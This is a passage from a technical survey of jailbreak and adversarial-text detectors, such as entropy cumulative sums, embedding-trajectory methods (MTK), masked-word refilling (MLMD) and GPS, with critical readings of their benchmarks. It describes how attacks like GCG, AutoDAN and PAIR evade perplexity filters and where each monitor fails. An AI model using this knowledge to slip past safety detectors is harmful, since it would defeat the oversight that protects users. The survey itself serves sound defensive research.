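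| Vicuna-7B | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.77 ± 0.08 | 0.71 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.80 ± 0.11 | 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.85 ± 0.08 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 ± 0.10 | 0.85 |

With the slack k set to 0, CPD has the highest F1 on every model, but on Vicuna-7B the margin is only 0.001 and a one-token window has the better AUROC, 0.85 against 0.82. On Vicuna-13B and Qwen2.5-7B the margin is 0.03, much smaller than the spread between splits. The evidence for CPD is firmest on the two LLaMA models. On the Vicuna models, CPD is clearly ahead at k = −0.5 but clearly behind at k = 0.5. A negative slack gave CPD its highest F1 on every model, but Alshaalan and Rodrigues kept k = 0 as their main setting because a negative slack falls outside the classical test.

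F1 hides how many benign prompts the detector flags. On LLaMA-2-7B, about 80% of the prompts that CPD flagged were attacks. Together with an F1 of 0.82, this implies a TPR of about 84% and an FPR of about 22%, far too high for blocking prompts outright. A separate, smaller experiment measured both rates directly, using 724 attacks from three methods and nearly 800 benign prompts. It also raised the perplexity of the benign prompts to two and three times that of the fluent attacks, choosing new thresholds each time:

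| Benign perplexity, relative to fluent attacks | CPD, TPR / FPR | 15-token windows, TPR / FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 84% / 29% | 82% / 37% |
| Twice as high | 83% / 20% | 80% / 49% |
| Three times as high | 84% / 18% | 100% / 99% |

In the last row, the windowed detector got its best F1 by flagging nearly everything. CPD improved, which supports the claim that it measures something other than high perplexity. With an FPR of 18%, CPD is still more suitable for choosing which prompts to check further, and Alshaalan and Rodrigues tried using it to decide when to call LLaMA Guard, a slower safety classifier.

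### Accumulation matters more than entropy

CPD differs from windowed perplexity in two ways, since it uses entropy instead of surprisal and a running sum instead of a window. Alshaalan and Rodrigues separated the two on LLaMA-2-7B by testing every combination. Each cell gives F1 and AUROC:

| | Surprisal | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Running sum, k = 0 | 0.874 / 0.918 | 0.818 / 0.878 |
| Window of one token | 0.734 / 0.783 | 0.699 / 0.706 |

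The running sum raises F1 by 0.12 to 0.14 with either entropy or surprisal. Surprisal detected the attacks better than entropy in both rows on this model, although the paper's title and its explanation of why fluent attacks are detectable both centre on entropy. Alshaalan and Rodrigues kept entropy because it allows a baseline from the system prompt. That reason is a little hard to follow, because a model also assigns a surprisal to each token of the system prompt.

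Part of the gain may come from length. A running sum has more chances to grow in a long prompt, whereas the average in a window doesn't grow with the prompt. The benchmark matched benign prompts to attacks by perplexity but not by length, and every attack contains a full request plus a suffix. If the attacks are longer on average, some of the running sum's advantage comes from detecting length, which the classifier by Alon and Kamfonas used explicitly. A benchmark matched on both perplexity and length would show whether length contributes to the gain.

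Entropy can also be computed from a model's intermediate layers, not just its final prediction. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) does this with the logit lens, a technique that converts a layer's internal vectors into a provisional prediction of the next token. According to the paper, jailbreaks produce a consistent pattern in how these entropies develop, and benign prompts lack the pattern or show its reverse.

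### Where the alarm sounds

An alarm inside the suffix could let an operator cut out the suspicious part or show a reviewer where to look. At the threshold with the best F1 on LLaMA-2-7B, 79.6% of the prompts that CPD flagged were attacks with alarms only inside the suffix. The other 20.4% were benign prompts, so all the attacks that CPD caught had alarms only inside the suffix. For windowed perplexity, that share works out at 76% of caught attacks with single-token windows and 31% with 20-token windows.

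Some of this difference comes from the scoring rules. A 20-token window that overlaps the start of the suffix counts as partly early, while a CPD alarm is a single token and can't straddle the boundary. CPD also needs time to accumulate evidence, and every suffix in the benchmark is at the end of the prompt, where a slow detector is most likely to fire. The figures measure where the alarm occurs, not how accurate the estimated start is, which matters more for removing the suffix.

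### Conditions for using CPD

Alshaalan and Rodrigues do not claim that CPD is optimal. Page's test has proven guarantees on how quickly it detects a change at a given false-alarm rate, but the proofs assume independent observations and true log-likelihood ratios. CPD meets neither assumption, because neighbouring tokens depend strongly on one another and entropy is a heuristic substitute for the ratio.

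The operator also needs the model's probabilities at every token of the prompt. The model computes these while processing the prompt, so a company that runs its own model already has them, and calculating entropy from them adds negligible work. Customers of a closed service that returns only text don't have access to them. The method needs no training, but in these tests the threshold came from labelled attacks and benign prompts, and at k = 0 the F1 advantage disappeared when the calibration data didn't include the attack family being tested.

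Third, Alshaalan and Rodrigues consider only optimised suffixes, leaving attacks at the start of a prompt and injections in retrieved documents to future work. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) proposes a similar method for injections surrounded by harmless text. It would compute the surprisal of each token with a small GPT-2 model, look for abrupt fluctuations, and use a cumulative sum to find the boundary of the inserted passage. The proposal had not been implemented. It assumes that benign documents produce a smooth series of surprisals, which is doubtful for documents containing names, tables or code. It also assumes that the injected passage differs from its surroundings in vocabulary and syntax, which may not be true of a politely worded instruction in an email.

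### Labelling tokens with their neighbours

The idea of using a token's neighbours is older than CPD. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*, gave every token a label, cᵢ = 1 for adversarial and 0 for normal, and chose the sequence of labels that minimises

Σ −[(1 − cᵢ) log p₀(xᵢ) + cᵢ log p₁] + λ Σ |cᵢ₊₁ − cᵢ| + μ Σ cᵢ.

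Here p₀ is the language model's probability for the token. For adversarial tokens, the method assumes that every printable token is equally likely, so p₁ is 1 divided by the number of printable tokens. The λ term adds a penalty each time the label changes between neighbouring tokens, and μ adjusts how readily the method labels tokens as adversarial.

In a toy example with a vocabulary of 1,024 printable tokens, labelling a token adversarial adds 10 bits to the total instead of the token's surprisal. Each label change adds λ = 4 bits, and μ is zero. A six-token prompt has surprisals of 2, 13, 2, 12, 13 and 12 bits. Labelling the second token adversarial would save 3 bits but add 8 for two label changes, so it stays normal. Labelling the last three adversarial saves 2 + 3 + 2 = 7 bits and adds only 4 for one label change, so the method marks them as the suffix. With λ = 0, it would also mark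 the second token, which might only be a rare name.

The saving on each token is a log-likelihood ratio, which makes this method closer to Page's test than CPD is. In the example, a run at the end of the prompt is labeled adversarial when its ratios add up to more than λ, much as Page's test raises an alarm when W reaches h. Unlike Page's test, Hu and colleagues' method labels the tokens after processing the whole text, so later tokens can change the labels of earlier ones.

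The tests used 107 prompts with GCG suffixes, along with requests without suffixes. Even with the smallest GPT-2 model, which runs on an ordinary processor, the method separated the two perfectly. With settings tuned for that model, 99.4% of the tokens it marked were in the suffix, and it found 95.9% of the suffix tokens. A probabilistic version estimates the probability that each token is adversarial and the probability that the whole prompt contains no adversarial tokens. For one request, the latter was 0.99997 without the suffix and about 10⁻²⁷ with it.

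The perfect score comes from an easy test. The benign set contained 107 clean English sentences, and zero false alarms in a sample that small is compatible with a true false positive rate of nearly 3%. All the attacks were GCG, which fits the method's assumption of random printable tokens well. The assumption fails for fluent suffixes, because a token's probability favours the adversarial label only if it is lower under the language model than under a random draw from the vocabulary. AutoDAN and BEAST choose tokens that are fairly likely under the model. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on attacks being contiguous and having high perplexity, and that it may need revision if attackers generate prompts differently.

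### Uncertainty in the model's reply

A detector can also measure the model's uncertainty as it writes its reply. In *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026) present SENTRY, which lets the model generate ten tokens of its reply and scores them. They reasoned that a safety-trained model is confident both when it answers ordinary questions and when it refuses a plainly harmful request with a stock phrase. They expected its confidence to drop after a successful jailbreak, because it would then be writing text of a kind it rarely saw in training.

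Despite the word "entropy" in the name, SENTRY's score uses the surprisal of each token that the model produced:

score = Σ −ln p(xᵢ) × rᵢ.

The weight rᵢ represents the token's importance. To compute it, SENTRY deletes the token from its sentence, measures how much the sentence's average word vector changes, and scales the results so that the weights add up to 1. It flags the prompt if the score exceeds the third quartile of scores on benign prompts, so it flags about a quarter of the benign prompts used for calibration.

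On Llama 3 8B, the middle half of the scores averaged 0.15 for benign prompts, 0.12 for plainly harmful ones and 0.44 for jailbreaks. SENTRY caught every successful jailbreak with a precision of 72%, for an F1 of 0.84. Llama Guard 3 1B, a small safety classifier given the same ten tokens, scored 0.63. On Vicuna 13B, SENTRY scored 0.45 and Llama Guard 0.88. Rubenbauer and colleagues attribute this to Vicuna's weak safety training. By their keyword count, it answered 86% of the plainly harmful requests without any jailbreak, so there was no confident refusal to contrast with the jailbreaks. The importance weights helped on only some models. On Llama 2 7B, an unweighted average of the surprisals also scored 0.84.

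The threshold looks unreliable. For Llama 3 8B it was 0.21, set using 50 benign prompts written by another language model. When Rubenbauer and colleagues scored 2,000 benign prompts from a public dataset, the middle half averaged 0.24, so a threshold of 0.21 would probably flag about half of the 2,000. They concluded that the 50 prompts generalise fairly well, but these results suggest that they do not.

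For most models, all 50 jailbreaks used the same template, which inserts colour names between the words and asks for a reply in a supposed cipher code. Instructions that odd could make the model uncertain even if the request were harmless. Only harmful requests got the template, so the results can't separate the effect of the jailbreak from that of its strange format.

SENTRY scores the first ten tokens of a reply, so the system must hold them back until the score is ready. It needs only the probability of each token the model produced, which some commercial services report, while CPD needs the full distribution at each position of the prompt. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the model's output probabilities for the first few tokens from a single pass, without generating a reply, but its classifier needs labelled attacks for training. In a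 side comparison on LLaMA-2-7B, Alshaalan and Rodrigues measured an F1 of 0.78 for this method and 0.82 for CPD, each with a standard deviation of 0.05, so the difference is too small to rank them.

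## Scores from a model's embeddings and its reaction to edits

A model's embeddings carry information about a text's meaning that the token probabilities behind perplexity and entropy leave out. A detector can check whether an input's embedding lies where those of benign texts usually do. It can also change a few words of the input and measure how much the embedding or the model's output changes. Both methods were first used with text classifiers, and detectors that use only the embedding's position have since done well against jailbreaks.

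### Distance from the benign cloud

The simplest anomaly score is the straight-line distance between a text's embedding and the centre of the embeddings of many benign texts. This score can miss unusual texts because benign embeddings usually vary more in some directions than in others. A text fairly close to the centre can still be very unusual if it differs from the centre in a direction where benign texts may hardly vary at all.

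The Mahalanobis distance takes the shape of the cloud into account:

d(z) = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)].

Here z is the embedding of the new text, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of the benign embeddings. The covariance matrix records how much each coordinate varies and how each pair of coordinates varies together.

Suppose each embedding has two coordinates, a and b. Across the benign texts, both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The benign texts then form a narrow ellipse along the line a = b, and the formula becomes d² = (a² + b² − 1.6ab)/0.36.

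| New text | Straight-line distance | Mahalanobis distance | Benign texts farther out |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 2.8 | 2.1 | 11% |
| (1, −1) | 1.4 | 3.2 | 0.7% |

The text at (1, −1) is half as far from the centre as the other text but more suspicious, because benign texts seldom have one high coordinate and one low one. The last column assumes that benign texts follow a two-dimensional normal distribution, in which the share beyond a distance d is exp(−d²/2).

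A text classifier allows a finer comparison because each class has its own cloud of embeddings. Colombo, Picot and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors*, trace this method to Yoo and colleagues (2022). The detector measures how far a text lies from the training texts of its predicted class. To escape detection, a negative review altered to get the label "positive" has to resemble real positive reviews. It may have crossed the boundary between the classes but still lie at the edge of the positive cloud.

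Real embeddings have many more than two coordinates. The standard BERT classifier uses 768, so Σ has 295,296 separate entries to estimate. With only a few thousand training texts per class, many of these estimates will be poor, and with fewer than 768 texts Σ has no inverse.

### LAROUSSE and the depth of a point

Colombo and colleagues built LAROUSSE to avoid the covariance matrix. It scores how central an embedding is within its predicted class, using a statistic called halfspace-mass depth:

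D(z) = the average, over random half-spaces that contain z, of the share of the class's training embeddings in the half-space.

A half-space is everything on one side of a flat cut through the space. In one dimension, a cut is a point on a line. Suppose the training values are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and there are four equally likely cuts at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. A new value of 3 shares its side of these cuts with 4, 3, 3 and 4 of the five training values, so its depth is the average fraction, 14/20, or 0.70. A new value of 5 shares its side with 4, 3, 2 and 1, so its depth is 0.50. LAROUSSE flags an input as suspicious when its depth falls below the threshold.

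A value of 70 would also get 0.50 in this example, because every cut falls within the training data. The depth shows that a point is outside the training data but may not show how far. The score also peaks in the middle of the data, so if a class has two separate groups of texts, an embedding in the empty space between them can look central.

LAROUSSE draws 10,000 random directions in the full space. For each one, it projects 32 randomly chosen training embeddings onto that direction and places a cut among the projected values. Scoring a new text takes 10,000 projections, which is little computation compared with running the classifier. The score isn't differentiable, so an attacker can't follow its gradient directly but could still search in other ways.

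Colombo and colleagues tested LAROUSSE on nine attacks against BERT and its retrained variant RoBERTa. The texts were film reviews (SST-2 and IMDB) and news items sorted by topic. They compared it with the Mahalanobis distance and with the likelihood that GPT-2 assigns to the text, which is closely related to perplexity. The false positive rates below are for a threshold that catches 90% of the attacks.

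| Score | BERT, AUROC | BERT, FPR | RoBERTa, AUROC | RoBERTa, FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 likelihood | 0.761 | 58.4% | 0.777 | 56.0% |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 0.888 | 49.7% | 0.899 | 44.1% |
| Mahalanobis, class scores | 0.901 | 32.3% | 0.900 | 31.9% |
| LAROUSSE, last layer | 0.920 | 32.1% | 0.934 | 29.0% |

Class scores are the raw numbers that the classifier turns into probabilities. When Colombo and colleagues computed the Mahalanobis distance on these instead of on the last layer, the false positive rate for BERT fell by 17 percentage points, while AUROC rose by only 0.013. LAROUSSE's false positive rate on BERT is then 0.2 points lower than the Mahalanobis distance's, with a standard deviation of more than 20 points across the tests. The choice of layer therefore mattered more than the choice of distance. An operator would probably choose the layer by trying both on known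 attacks, even though neither score needs attack examples to compute.

Results also varied widely around these averages. On SST-2, whose texts are mostly single sentences, LAROUSSE's false positive rate ranged from under 10% for one attack to over 70% for another. On IMDB, drawing a different set of benign test texts changed the rate by more than 30 percentage points for two attacks. GPT-2's likelihood, the weakest score overall, did about as well as LAROUSSE on DeepWordBug, an attack that introduces typing errors. Attacks that replace whole words were harder to detect with both LAROUSSE and the Mahalanobis distance than attacks that alter characters.

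### Following a prompt through the layers

A chatbot doesn't sort prompts into classes, so there is no cluster of embeddings for each class to measure a prompt against. Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK) uses its 1,600 reference prompts instead. The benign half has 300 prompts each from the instruction datasets Dolly and Alpaca, and 200 harmless prompts that contain alarming words. The malicious half consists of harmful requests without jailbreaks.

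For every prompt, MTK takes the embedding of the last token at each layer, since that token has drawn on everything before it. The detector then proceeds as follows:

1. At each layer, it sorts the 1,600 bank prompts by their distance from the new prompt.
2. It finds the ten nearest benign prompts and averages their positions in the sorted list.
3. It puts these averages in layer order, giving one number per layer. This list is the prompt's trajectory.
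4. It passes the trajectory to an Isolation Forest trained only on benign trajectories, which returns the anomaly score.

If the ten nearest prompts in the bank are all benign, their ranks are 1 to 10 and the average is 5.5. If all 800 malicious prompts are nearer than any benign one, the ten nearest benign prompts have ranks 801 to 810 and the average is 805.5. The table shows the calculation for an invented bank of three benign prompts (B) and three malicious ones (M), listed from nearest to farthest. Here the average covers only the two nearest benign prompts.

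| Layer | Around a benign prompt | Average rank | Around a jailbreak | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | B B M B M M | 1.5 | M M B B M B | 3.5 |
| Middle | B M B B M M | 2 | M M M B B B | 4.5 |
| Late | B B B M M M | 1.5 | B M B M M B | 2 |

The two prompts look almost alike in the late layer, so a detector that examined only that layer would have little basis for distinguishing them. Their full trajectories, (1.5, 2, 1.5) and (3.5, 4.5, 2), are easy to tell apart.

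The invented jailbreak follows the pattern that *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* describes for AutoDAN. A jailbreak contains a harmful request, so in earlier and middle layers it tends to lie near the malicious prompts. If it works, the model ends up treating it as something to answer, and in deeper layers it moves towards the benign prompts. Many jailbreaks move back and forth between the two groups several times, and the layers where this happens differ between models and even between prompts, which is why it makes sense to record all the layers instead of choosing one. Ranks discard the distances, which depend on how each model scales its internal coordinates.

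### MTK on ten attacks

The paper tested MTK on ten jailbreak families and four open chat models, with 500 jailbreaks and 500 benign prompts per family. These are its AUROC values:

| Attack | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 0.927 | 0.961 | 0.990 | 0.957 |
| DrAttack | 0.959 | 0.968 | 0.945 | 0.956 |
| IJP | 0.924 | 0.909 | 0.943 | 0.937 |
| JailJudge | 0.929 | 0.949 | 0.918 | 0.921 |
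| GCG | 0.929 | 0.981 | 0.976 | 0.957 |
| PAIR | 0.953 | 0.940 | 0.977 | 0.922 |
| PAP | 0.944 | 0.891 | 0.924 | 0.895 |
| SAA | 0.961 | 0.938 | 0.960 | 0.835 |
| TAP | 0.956 | 0.952 | 0.955 | 0.947 |
| Zulu | 0.922 | 0.949 | 0.938 | 0.910 |
| Average | 0.940 | 0.944 | 0.953 | 0.923 |

MTK had the highest AUROC of eight detectors in 31 of the 40 combinations. SelfDefend, which uses GPT-3.5 to judge each prompt, came second overall, with an average AUROC between 0.84 and 0.86 on each model. MTK's consistency across attacks is at least as impressive as its average, since it detected fluent attacks such as PAIR and TAP about as well as GCG suffixes. A perplexity detector's results would differ sharply between those two groups.

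Detectors that relied on fewer layers were erratic. HSF, a small classifier that uses the last layer, had an AUROC of 0.976 against SAA prompts on Vicuna and 0.002 on Llama-3. On Llama-3 it scored almost every SAA prompt lower than almost every benign prompt, so any threshold low enough to catch the attacks would also flag nearly all benign prompts. An outlier detector is less vulnerable to this reversal because it can flag both unusually high and unusually low values.

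A high AUROC can hide a low detection rate, as with the SAA prompts that MTK missed on Llama-2. The paper reports true positive rates at several thresholds only for GCG prompts. MTK caught 93% of those prompts at a false positive rate of 5%, 74% at 1% and 19% at 0.1%. The last figure deserves little weight, because 0.1% of the 500 benign prompts is half a prompt.

Several design choices affected the result more than the paper's summary suggests. The following averages are for AutoDAN, DrAttack and GCG on Llama-2:

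| Change to MTK | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| None (800 prompts of each kind, Isolation Forest) | 0.938 |
| 200 prompts of each kind | 0.838 |
| 1,200 prompts of each kind | 0.912 |
| 1,600 prompts of each kind | 0.906 |
| One-class SVM as the outlier detector | 0.878 |
| PCA as the outlier detector | 0.814 |

The paper's averages fall slightly once the bank grows past 800 prompts of each kind, although it describes larger banks as bringing marginal gains. It also calls performance consistently strong across outlier detectors, but using PCA lowers MTK's AUROC by 0.12. When the benign and malicious halves of the bank each came from a single dataset, AUROC averaged 0.880 over the combinations tested. An operator who builds a bank from other prompts should probably expect an AUROC closer to that than to 0.94.

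The paper made its test jailbreaks from requests in AdvBench, which also supplied 100 of the 800 malicious prompts in the bank. Some test jailbreaks could be disguised versions of requests already in the bank. This overlap probably explains little of the result, because malicious prompts taken only from another dataset, SafeRLHF, gave an average of 0.884, against 0.885 for AdvBench alone.

### Measuring shape instead of position

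CurvaLID, a detector from 2025, applies the same approach to the geometric shape that embeddings form. One of its features is local intrinsic dimensionality, which estimates in how many directions the data spread out around a given point. The estimate depends on how quickly the number of neighbours grows with the search radius. If doubling the radius raises the number from 10 to 20, the data locally resemble a line, with a dimension of 1. A rise to 40 suggests a surface, with a dimension of 2, and a rise to 80 suggests a solid, with a dimension of log₂(80/10) = 3.

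The other feature is curvature. The embeddings of a prompt's words, taken in order, trace a path, and curvature measures how sharply that path turns from one word to the next. The path should turn more sharply for a string of unrelated tokens than for an ordinary sentence. CurvaLID computes its features from separate word embeddings, not the chatbot's hidden states, so an operator could place it in front of a closed model. An operator couldn't do this with MTK, which needs the hidden state at every layer.

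### Replacing rare words

Detectors that edit the input rely on how attack programs work. A typical program changes one word at a time until the classifier's label flips. The finished text is therefore only just past the boundary between two classes, and another small edit may flip the label back. A normal text usually lies farther from the boundary and keeps its label when edited.

Mozes and colleagues used this in a 2021 method called frequency-guided word substitution. They had observed that attack programs tend to choose replacement words that are rare in the classifier's training data. The detector therefore replaces each word below a frequency threshold with a more common synonym and checks how much the classifier's output changes. Suppose an attacker has changed "dull" to "vapid" in a negative review and obtained a positive label. The detector would swap "vapid" for a common synonym,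 perhaps "dull" itself, and the label would turn negative again.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection*, later tested this method on IMDB and on AG News, a collection of news articles. They used four classifiers and equal numbers of normal and altered texts. Over the eight combinations of dataset and classifier, accuracy averaged 87% against the PWWS attack and 82% against TextFooler. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the detector is well suited to undoing PWWS because both take their synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database. They report no figures for attacks that alter characters, because the detector can't find a synonym for a word such as "amateirish".

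### Masking and refilling words

Zhang and colleagues' own detector, MLMD, doesn't need a list of synonyms. It uses a masked language model, which learns by predicting hidden words from the text on both sides. The detector hides one word, asks RoBERTa for the three most likely words in that position and classifies the three resulting texts. It repeats this for every word. The score is the share of these versions that keep the label of the original input:

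S(x) = (number of refilled versions with the same label as x) / (number of refilled versions).

Normal texts should score close to 1, so the detector flags an input when S is below the threshold.

Suppose an attacker has altered one letter in "the acting is truly amateurish" and the classifier now labels the sentence positive. Refilling each of the five words twice, one word at a time, gives ten versions. The labels below are invented.

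| Hidden word | First refill | Label | Second refill | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | the | positive | his | negative |
| acting | acting | positive | plot | positive |
| is | is | positive | was | positive |
| truly | truly | positive | really | negative |
| amateirish | awful | negative | terrible | negative |

Six of the ten versions stay positive, so S = 0.6. If the unaltered sentence keeps its negative label in all ten versions, its score is 1.0, and a threshold of 0.8 separates the two.

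Two of the flips come from removing the altered word. The other two come from edits elsewhere in the sentence, and they occur only because the altered text is so close to the boundary. Flips of this second kind are essential in longer texts. If one word in a 200-word review has been altered, only 1 in 200 versions removes it, so S can't fall below 0.995 unless other edits also flip the label. Four of the ten versions in the example restore the hidden word and reproduce the input exactly, so they always keep its label and provide no information.

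Benign text can lose points too. The words "the acting is truly" don't show whether the writer liked the film, and if RoBERTa completes a positive review with "awful", the label should flip. One such word makes a large difference in a short text. Accuracy peaked at 90.1% on SST-2, where texts average 20 words, compared with 98.4% on AG News and 96.7% on IMDB. Length is probably not the whole explanation, since accuracy was lower on IMDB than on AG News even though IMDB reviews are five times as long.

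On AG News and IMDB, MLMD's accuracy ranged from 88.6% to 98.4% over four classifiers and four attacks. WDR, a detector trained on how removing individual words changes the classifier's output, ranged from 79.9% to 97.0%. MLMD's advantage over WDR was largest on IMDB with the ALBERT classifier, where its accuracy against PWWS was 94.7%, compared with 80.1% for WDR. On the BERT classifiers, the two were about equally accurate. Frequency-guided substitution was more accurate than MLMD in one case, also against PWWS.

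Zhang and colleagues also tried a version that used the classifier's confidence instead of its labels. It did only slightly better, so access to the predicted label is enough. They chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on labelled normal and altered texts, so MLMD needs some attack examples even though it trains no classifier.

### Guided Perturbation Sensitivity

MLMD edits every word and counts how often the label changes. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) edits only the words most important to the classifier's prediction and measures how far the embedding moves. GPS has four steps.

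It first ranks the words by importance, using the gradient to calculate how strongly the classifier's loss would respond to a small change in each word's embedding. For a word made of several tokens, it adds up the tokens' values.

It then takes the 20 most important words and masks them one at a time. For each masked version it averages the last-layer embeddings of all the tokens into a single vector ẽₖ and compares this with the vector e of the full text:

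sₖ = 1 − (e · ẽₖ)/(‖e‖ ‖ẽₖ‖).

This is the cosine distance, which is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction. For example, the distance between (3, 4) and (4, 3) is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04.

Finally, the detector arranges the importance and sensitivity values in the order of the words, with zeros for words it didn't mask. A BiLSTM, a small neural network that reads a sequence in both directions, classifies this pattern as benign or adversarial. Tuck and Verma trained it on labelled examples of both kinds.

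Tuck and Verma tested GPS with two classifiers, three datasets and three attacks, making 18 combinations. TextFooler and BERT-Attack replace words, while DeepWordBug misspells them. Masking a word moved the embedding by an average of 0.028 in altered texts and 0.014 in benign ones. They interpret this as evidence that altered words are unusually unstable. However, when they masked 20 words at random, the embedding still moved 1.88 times as far in altered texts as in benign ones, compared with 1.93 times for words ranked by gradient. This suggests that the whole text becomes less stable, including the words that the attacker didn't change.

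Choosing the right words helped the final classifier considerably. The next table shows the accuracy for each attack, averaged over the six combinations. TextShield combines several gradient measures, and the sharpness detector searches for small changes that sharply increase the classifier's loss.

| Detector | BERT-Attack | TextFooler | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPS, words ranked by gradient | 83% | 89% | 93% |
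| GPS, random words | 71% | 78% | 83% |
| TextShield | 81% | 86% | 85% |
| Sharpness | 85% | 87% | 85% |

GPS does better than the sharpness detector on TextFooler and clearly better on DeepWordBug, but worse on BERT-Attack. Tuck and Verma give GPS's accuracy as over 85%. That is true of its average, 88.5%, but five of the 18 combinations are below 85%, all of them with BERT-Attack. The lowest is 75.5%.

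They also checked whether ranking methods that put the altered words near the top led to better detection. This was generally true for BERT-Attack and TextFooler, with rank correlations of 0.66 and 0.52, but there was no such relationship for DeepWordBug. On IMDB, selecting words at random still gave about 93% accuracy against DeepWordBug, so the misspellings seem to disturb the embedding of the whole review. GPS is therefore more reliable for locating replaced words than misspelled ones.

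Training on one attack and testing on another gave mixed results. A detector trained on TextFooler reached an F1 of 0.92 on DeepWordBug, slightly better than its 0.90 on TextFooler. One trained on DeepWordBug scored 0.94 on that attack but 0.65 on BERT-Attack, slightly worse than flagging every text as adversarial. Switching datasets hurt performance less. GPS trained on Yelp reviews scored 0.88 on both Yelp and IMDB.

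### Comparing the two mechanisms

The detectors in this section make quite different demands on an operator:

| Detector | Access to the model | Extra model runs per input | Attack examples | Attacks tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAROUSSE | Last-layer embedding, predicted class | None | None for the score | Nine, on text classifiers |
| MTK | Embeddings at every layer | None | 800 harmful requests, no jailbreaks | Ten jailbreak families |
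| Frequency-guided substitution | Classifier output | One | For tuning | Two that replace words |
| MLMD | Predicted label | Three per word, plus refilling | For the threshold | Four, two of them altering characters |
| GPS | Gradients and last-layer embeddings | 20, plus one gradient calculation | For training | Three, one of them altering characters |

Detectors that use position need access to the model's internals but add little computation, because the model produces the embeddings anyway. For a model with 32 layers, MTK makes 51,200 comparisons between each prompt and its bank of embeddings, which is little computation next to generating a reply. Storing the bank takes about 420 megabytes for Llama-2-7B, whose embeddings each contain 4,096 numbers, at two bytes per number.

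Editing can work with much less access to the model, as MLMD shows, but it requires many extra runs. The average IMDB review has 215 words, so MLMD has to classify 645 versions of it. GPS limits the number of runs by masking a fixed number of words. With five words masked, it kept more than 98% of the performance it had with 50. However, GPS also needs gradients, which a service that returns only labels doesn't provide.

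The tests of LAROUSSE and the three editing detectors all used attacks that change a few words or letters to flip a label. A jailbreak doesn't flip a label, so an editing detector has to edit the prompt, let the chatbot reply to each version and compare the replies. That takes far more computation than running a small classifier again.

SmoothLLM, which the MTK paper included in its comparison, works roughly this way. It makes ten copies of the prompt, randomly changes 10% of each and takes a majority vote on the results. A GCG suffix depends on an exact string of tokens, so random changes should break it. Against GCG, SmoothLLM reached an AUROC of 0.970 on Llama-3 but only 0.551 on Llama-2. It did worse than chance in 11 of the 40 combinations of attack and model, and its lowest score was 0.180, against DrAttack on Llama-2. These figures come from the paper of a competing detector, so they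 may not show SmoothLLM at its best. Still, a jailbreak that works through its meaning can survive many typing errors, so a detector that relies on random changes to break the attack may miss it.

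## Combining features and identifying the attack type

Perplexity and embeddings help detect different kinds of attack, and a trained classifier can combine them into one score. The same kind of classifier can also estimate which attack method produced a text, but it makes many more mistakes at that.

### From several features to one probability

The detector lists its measurements in a fixed order, which gives a feature vector x = (x₁, x₂, …, xₙ). A detector for prompt injections might include structural features, such as whether a retrieved document contains commands addressed to an AI system. Logistic regression, the simplest common way to combine features, multiplies each one by a weight, adds a constant b and converts the total into a probability:

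z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ
p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Suppose a detector uses windowed perplexity, prompt length and the embedding's distance from the benign centre. Each feature is measured in standard deviations above the benign average. The weights are 1, 0.5 and 1, and b is −3.5.

| Invented prompt | Perplexity | Length | Distance | z | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request with a GCG suffix | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.73 |
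| Fluent jailbreak | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| Short list of chemical names | 3 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| Long ordinary email | 0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | −1.75 | 0.15 |

A threshold of 0.5 flags both attacks and passes both benign prompts. No threshold on a single feature could do this, because the chemical names have a higher perplexity than the fluent jailbreak, the email is the longest prompt, and both benign prompts lie farther from the benign centre than the GCG prompt does.

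Training chooses the weights that minimise the total loss over labelled examples. Each attack adds −ln p to the loss and each benign text adds −ln(1 − p). The GCG prompt above adds 0.31, but it would add 3.0 if the detector had given it a probability of only 0.05, so confident mistakes affect the weights most.

Each extra standard deviation of perplexity adds 1 to z, which multiplies the odds of an attack by about 2.7. This effect is the same for short and long prompts. Boosted trees, which Alon and Kamfonas used, can make the effect depend on length. They replace the weighted sum with a sum of small decision trees, each of which applies a few yes-or-no tests and returns a number. Training adds the trees one at a time, fitting each to the errors left by the earlier ones. For example, one tree might add 2 to z if perplexity is above 2 and length is above 0, which would raise the score of the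 GCG prompt but not that of the chemical names.

The resulting probability assumes that attacks are as common in use as they were in training. If half the training examples were attacks but only 1% of real inputs are, adding ln(0.01/0.99), or about −4.6, to every z corrects for the difference. The GCG prompt's probability then drops from 73% to under 3%. The correction doesn't change the order of the prompts, so the uncorrected number still works as a score, but an operator shouldn't read it as the probability of an attack.

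### One detector per attack, or one for all

A detector trained on a single attack may learn only the patterns typical of that attack. *Rethinking Textual Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Language Models* (Wang, Bao and colleagues, 2022) compared such specific detectors with a general one. All were BERT models that learned their own features while being fine-tuned to output the probability that an attack program had altered a text.

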